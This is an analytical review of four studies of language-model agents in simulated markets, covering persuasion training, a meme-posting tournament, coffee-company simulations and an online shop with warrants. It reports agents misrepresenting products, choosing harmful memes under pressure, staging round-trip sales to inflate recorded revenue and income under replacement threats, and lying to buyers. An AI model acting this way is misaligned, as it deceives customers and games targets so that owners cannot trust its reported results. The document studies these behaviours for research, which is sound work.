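In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 characters played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the characters' comments.

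Each trained model then competed against its untrained version, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. It flagged messages that misrepresented the product or, in the other two markets, contained a number that was not in the source. The table covers the variant with comments.

| Market | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
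| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which look much larger. It reports Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% as "188.6% more disinformation". The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training variants.

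The trained models won more often and in most cases misbehaved more often, but misconduct explains little of the gain in sales. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches. If all of these had won for certain instead of half the time, Llama's win rate would have risen by 1.3 points. It rose by 5.9, so at least 4.6 points came from pitches with no flag. Populist language is harder to rule out as a cause of the election gains, because it appeared in 25% to 30% of the trained models' statements.

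Llama's social media posts won more often and contained fewer invented numbers, so competition can also reward better conduct. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, income and similar facts, the models again gained in all three markets. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales rose again, but invented numbers in election statements did not rise on average.

The sales gain carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 choices. To estimate how much honesty lowers the win rate, the researchers would need to train another model on the same audience after discarding every flagged message, then calculate the difference between the two trained models' win rates.

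### Harmful memes and a ten-agent tournament

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured earnings and misconduct in the same market. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, read about viral events and chose a meme for each one and an online community to post it in. They earned karma, a score modelled on upvotes. Harmful memes contained slurs, mockery of groups such as disabled people, fabricated claims or calls for harm. The agents knew that an edgy or offensive meme had a 30% chance of removal, with a penalty, but not how much karma each meme would earn.

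Each model first played alone. In the ordinary version, it had to grow its karma from 15,000 to 25,000. In the pressured version, the target was 50,000, and the prompt described a losing streak and a threat of elimination. Under pressure, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. Six earned less than in the ordinary version and four earned more. GPT-5.1's harmful choices rose from 39% to 61%, while its return fell from 351% to 55%.

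A follow-up with three of the models tested the parts of the prompt separately. Neither telling the models to pursue karma aggressively nor threatening language alone increased harmful choices, but adding a calmly worded elimination rule raised them from 29.6% to 38.8%.

In the tournament, all ten agents competed on the same events and could see a leaderboard. Agents that chose the same community in a round each lost 30% of their karma from that round.

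| Rank | Model | Final karma | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-235B | 74,309 | 21.7% |
| 2 | GPT-5.1 | 71,752 | 21.7% |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68,781 | 23.3% |
| 4 | Mistral Large | 54,465 | 50.0% |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 53,231 | 29.2% |
| 6 | Mistral Small 4 | 52,913 | 29.2% |
| 7 | Qwen3-32B | 51,886 | 62.5% |
| 8 | Qwen3-8B | 50,827 | 45.8% |
| 9 | Gemma3-12B | 39,939 | 87.5% |
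| 10 | Gemma3-27B | 32,465 | 91.7% |

The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places. The ranking doesn't show that avoiding harmful choices caused this, since a stronger model may both choose better memes and avoid harmful ones. Sakib and colleagues therefore recalculated each agent's score, replacing the results of its harmful choices with its average result from high-quality funny memes. Nine of the ten agents would have earned more karma. Gemma3-27B would have gained 25,048 and Gemma3-12B 21,257, but both would still have finished below the top three's actual scores, so harmful choices account for only part of their deficit.

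### How the penalties decide the result

The tournament's result depends heavily on the removal rule. Let *b* be a meme's base karma. In the right community, a post earns 6*b*, and a harmful post that moderators remove loses 4*b* instead. At a 30% removal rate, a harmful meme's expected karma is

$$0.7 \times 6b - 0.3 \times 4b = 3b$$

A safe meme with the same base karma earns 6*b*. Harmful memes have slightly higher base karma on average, but not enough to make up the difference. The next table compares the best harmful and the best safe meme over 98 events. The same formula gives the figure for no removals.

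| Removal rate | Best harmful meme | Best safe meme | Events in which the harmful meme earns less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,707 | 5,425 | 39 of 98 |
| 10% | 4,756 | 5,425 | 70 of 98 |
| 20% | 3,805 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |
| 30% | 2,854 | 5,425 | 98 of 98 |

At removal rates of 20% and above, a ban on harmful memes has a price of zero, because a perfect player would never choose one. At 10%, harmful memes earn less on average but more in 28 events, so a ban would have a positive price. With no removals, the price would be at least 282 karma per event, or about 5%. Whether restraint pays in this market therefore depends on the removal rate. Sakib and colleagues chose the 30% rate to create tension between karma and risk, and did not match it to a real platform.

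The agents' behaviour did not follow these payoffs closely. Raising the removal rate from 30% to 50% did not make harmful choices less common, even though at 50% harmful choices earned an average of 504 karma, compared with 3,076 for other choices. The pressured prompt may have misled the agents about what they needed to do. It attributed their losses to conservative play and set a target of about 1,365 karma per round, but the best safe meme earned about four times as much.

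The paper also reports that agents chose harmful memes 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. Agents that often post harmful memes also have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds that follow a removal. The difference therefore does not show that removals made agents more likely to choose harmful memes.

### Why a ban can raise an agent's earnings

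If a ban raises an agent's earnings, the measured gap between its unrestricted and restricted earnings is negative, as it was for the badly trained baseline in the two-road example.

Suppose a safe meme earns 6 points and a harmful one earns 3. An agent that chooses each half the time earns 4.5 on average, and banning the harmful meme raises this to 6. A perfect player would earn 6 with or without the ban, so the price of morality is zero.

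This reasoning assumes that rivals behave the same whether or not the agent is constrained. If rivals respond to a binding commitment, as in some of the economic models, even a perfect optimizer can earn more with a constraint than without one.

### Fake sales between coffee companies

In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents run two coffee farms, two roasting companies and two retailers. They negotiate prices, buy and sell stock, and pay invoices. In the main experiment, eight models took turns running one roasting company for 90 simulated days, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five businesses. Each agent's goal was to maximize its own net income.

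The researchers observed no misconduct. None of the eight models traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, with an average of $15,925, and GPT-6 Astra came second with $14,369. Competition for profit alone did not produce the fraud that appeared later.

The researchers then gave both roasters a target for 30 days, either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income. No model had reached either amount in 30 days without a target. The researchers wrote in the prompt that they would replace an agent that missed its target, and they let the agent choose how to reach it. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and four different models took turns running the other.

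When the target was revenue, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue, although the two debts cancelled out. When the target was net income, each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000, because the overpriced coffee it had bought stayed on its books as inventory instead of counting as an expense.

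This second scheme depended on an accounting rule. Most of the profit disappeared when the simulation reduced overpriced stock to its market value at the end of the period. The table shows in how many runs out of three the roasters made such trades.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock not revalued | Income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
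| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same targets but never took part in the fraud. Under the revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed a swap on the first day, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined because the revenue would have had no economic substance. The fraud needed two willing companies, so counting only completed trades with this partner would not have revealed GPT-6 Astra's tendency to violate the rules.

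Revaluing the stock did not end the attempts to inflate income. Near the end of the run, two GPT-6 Astra agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers and then sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

Sugiura and colleagues also tried adding one sentence to the revenue-target prompt, either a warning about an external audit or a ban on revenue without economic substance. GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters.

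| Prompt | Runs with inflated trades | Revenue | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target only | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| With audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| With ban | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

The ban halved recorded revenue, which is a large loss if revenue is the task reward. But the missing revenue had brought in no money, so an owner who wanted cash would not have missed it. Net income fell because the agents tried to reach the target honestly by selling coffee below cost, and on average they still fell short. Much of the apparent loss from honesty here comes from a badly chosen reward.

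### Warrants in an online market

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers see only the advertisement. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played all ten sellers and all ten buyers over ten rounds. The researchers ran each condition five times.

Prices are fixed at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest. High-quality goods cost $4 to make and low-quality goods $2. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, an honest low-quality sale earns $1, and selling a low-quality item as high quality earns $6. With a production budget of $18 per round, a seller can make nine low-quality items and earn $54 by lying about all of them. The best honest mix is four high-quality items and one low-quality item, which earns $17. If buyers keep buying, the price of honesty is $37 per round,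 or 69% of what the lying seller earns.

The sellers took little of this gain. When buyers' ratings were the only check on them, they lied in about 13% of sales, although buyers bought everything on offer.

In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to their claims. A seller who warrants a claim of high quality stakes $8, and a buyer who receives a worse item can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake. A seller who lies under warrant loses $2 if the buyer challenges the claim. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, that seller earns 6 − 8*p* dollars on average, so honest sellers earn more when *p* is above one quarter.

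Lei and colleagues tested both versions without added pressure and with three different messages to the sellers. Each cell gives two averages per run, the first for ratings alone and the second for ratings with warrants.

| Message to sellers | Deceptive sales | Total seller profit | Total buyer benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 → 14.0 | $1,234 → $1,625 | $776 → $1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 → 0.0 | $1,506 → $1,584 | $1,432 → $1,584 |
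| Price war | 9.8 → 8.0 | $1,449 → $1,530 | $1,351 → $1,450 |
| Urgent debts | 9.6 → 1.0 | $1,543 → $1,575 | $1,447 → $1,565 |

Without added pressure, warrants cut deceptive sales by 69% and raised earnings for both buyers and sellers. Sellers earned more because they made more goods and far more of them were high quality, not because honesty had become more profitable per item. They spent $1,652 of their $1,800 total budget on production instead of $1,146.

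The 14.0 deceptive sales that remained earned exactly $84, or $6 each, so the sellers lost no stakes on them. Sellers could still lie without attaching a warrant and keep the same full profit as before, but they lied less often.

Warrants gave less protection in the price war, where deceptive sales fell only from 9.8 to 8.0. The researchers suggest that a price war reduces profit margins and makes honesty less attractive. But the message only described competitors cutting prices, while actual prices and margins stayed the same. The difference is also uncertain, because the standard deviations for the two versions were 6.6 and 7.8.

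Deception was no more common with any of the messages than in the market without them. However, sellers could talk to each other only in the conditions with messages, so the experiment does not separate the effect of pressure from that of conversation.

### Gain and tendency compared

| Study | Gain from violation | Tendency to violate | Effect of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Not measured separately from the gain from training | Usually rose with training | Not tested |
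| Sakib and colleagues | None for a perfect player at 30% removal | 22% to 92% of tournament choices | More frequent removal lowered the gain but did not reduce harmful choices |
| Sugiura and colleagues | About twice the recorded revenue, but no extra cash | Depended on both companies' models | Revaluing stock removed most of the gain; a warning or ban stopped the inflated trades |
| Lei and colleagues | $6 for a lie, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale | About 13% of sales with ratings alone | A challenged warrant turned the gain into a loss, and deception fell |

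In the meme market that Sakib and colleagues studied, agents made harmful posts without gaining from them. In Lei and colleagues' online shop with ratings alone, sellers could gain by lying but seldom lied on their own. A regulator who studied only payoffs would therefore mispredict behaviour in both markets. An employer in the meme market has a commercial reason to ban harmful posts and faces no competitive pressure to allow them. In the online shop, a company could earn more than its rivals by instructing its agents to lie.

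Rules can also change behaviour without changing payoffs. The audit warning in the coffee market was a sentence in the prompt with no fine attached, yet the inflated trades stopped. Such a warning might stop working if agents learned that no audits took place. Revaluing stock is harder to ignore because it removes most of the profit, although GPT-6 Astra still looked for ways around it.

### What simulated markets cannot establish about firms

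These experiments can show that a model is capable of misconduct under stated conditions, but not how much a real company would gain from it, because the researchers chose the payoffs. For example, harmful memes would be profitable in most events if the removal rate were set to zero, and lying in the online shop would be unprofitable if buyers stopped trusting unwarranted claims.

A company can also respond in ways that these agents could not. If harmful posts lost money, managers could notice after a month and change the instructions or replace the model. They could also decide that fraud is worth the risk and tell their agents to commit it. The simulations lasted at most 90 days and had no lasting consequences, while real companies face prosecution, lawsuits and customers who remember for years.

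The pressure was also artificial, since few employees are told in writing that only revenue matters for keeping their job. An agent that recognises a simulation may treat fraud as a move in a game. The results come from a few runs of particular models, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra behaved so differently under the same target that neither represents AI agents in general.

Some of the agents' behaviour matches evidence from people. Lei and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which warrants also reduced cheating when AI sellers dealt with human buyers, and a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Evidence about a company's incentives would have to come from real sales. A marketplace that introduced warrants in some product categories before others could compare sellers' profits and buyers' complaints between them.
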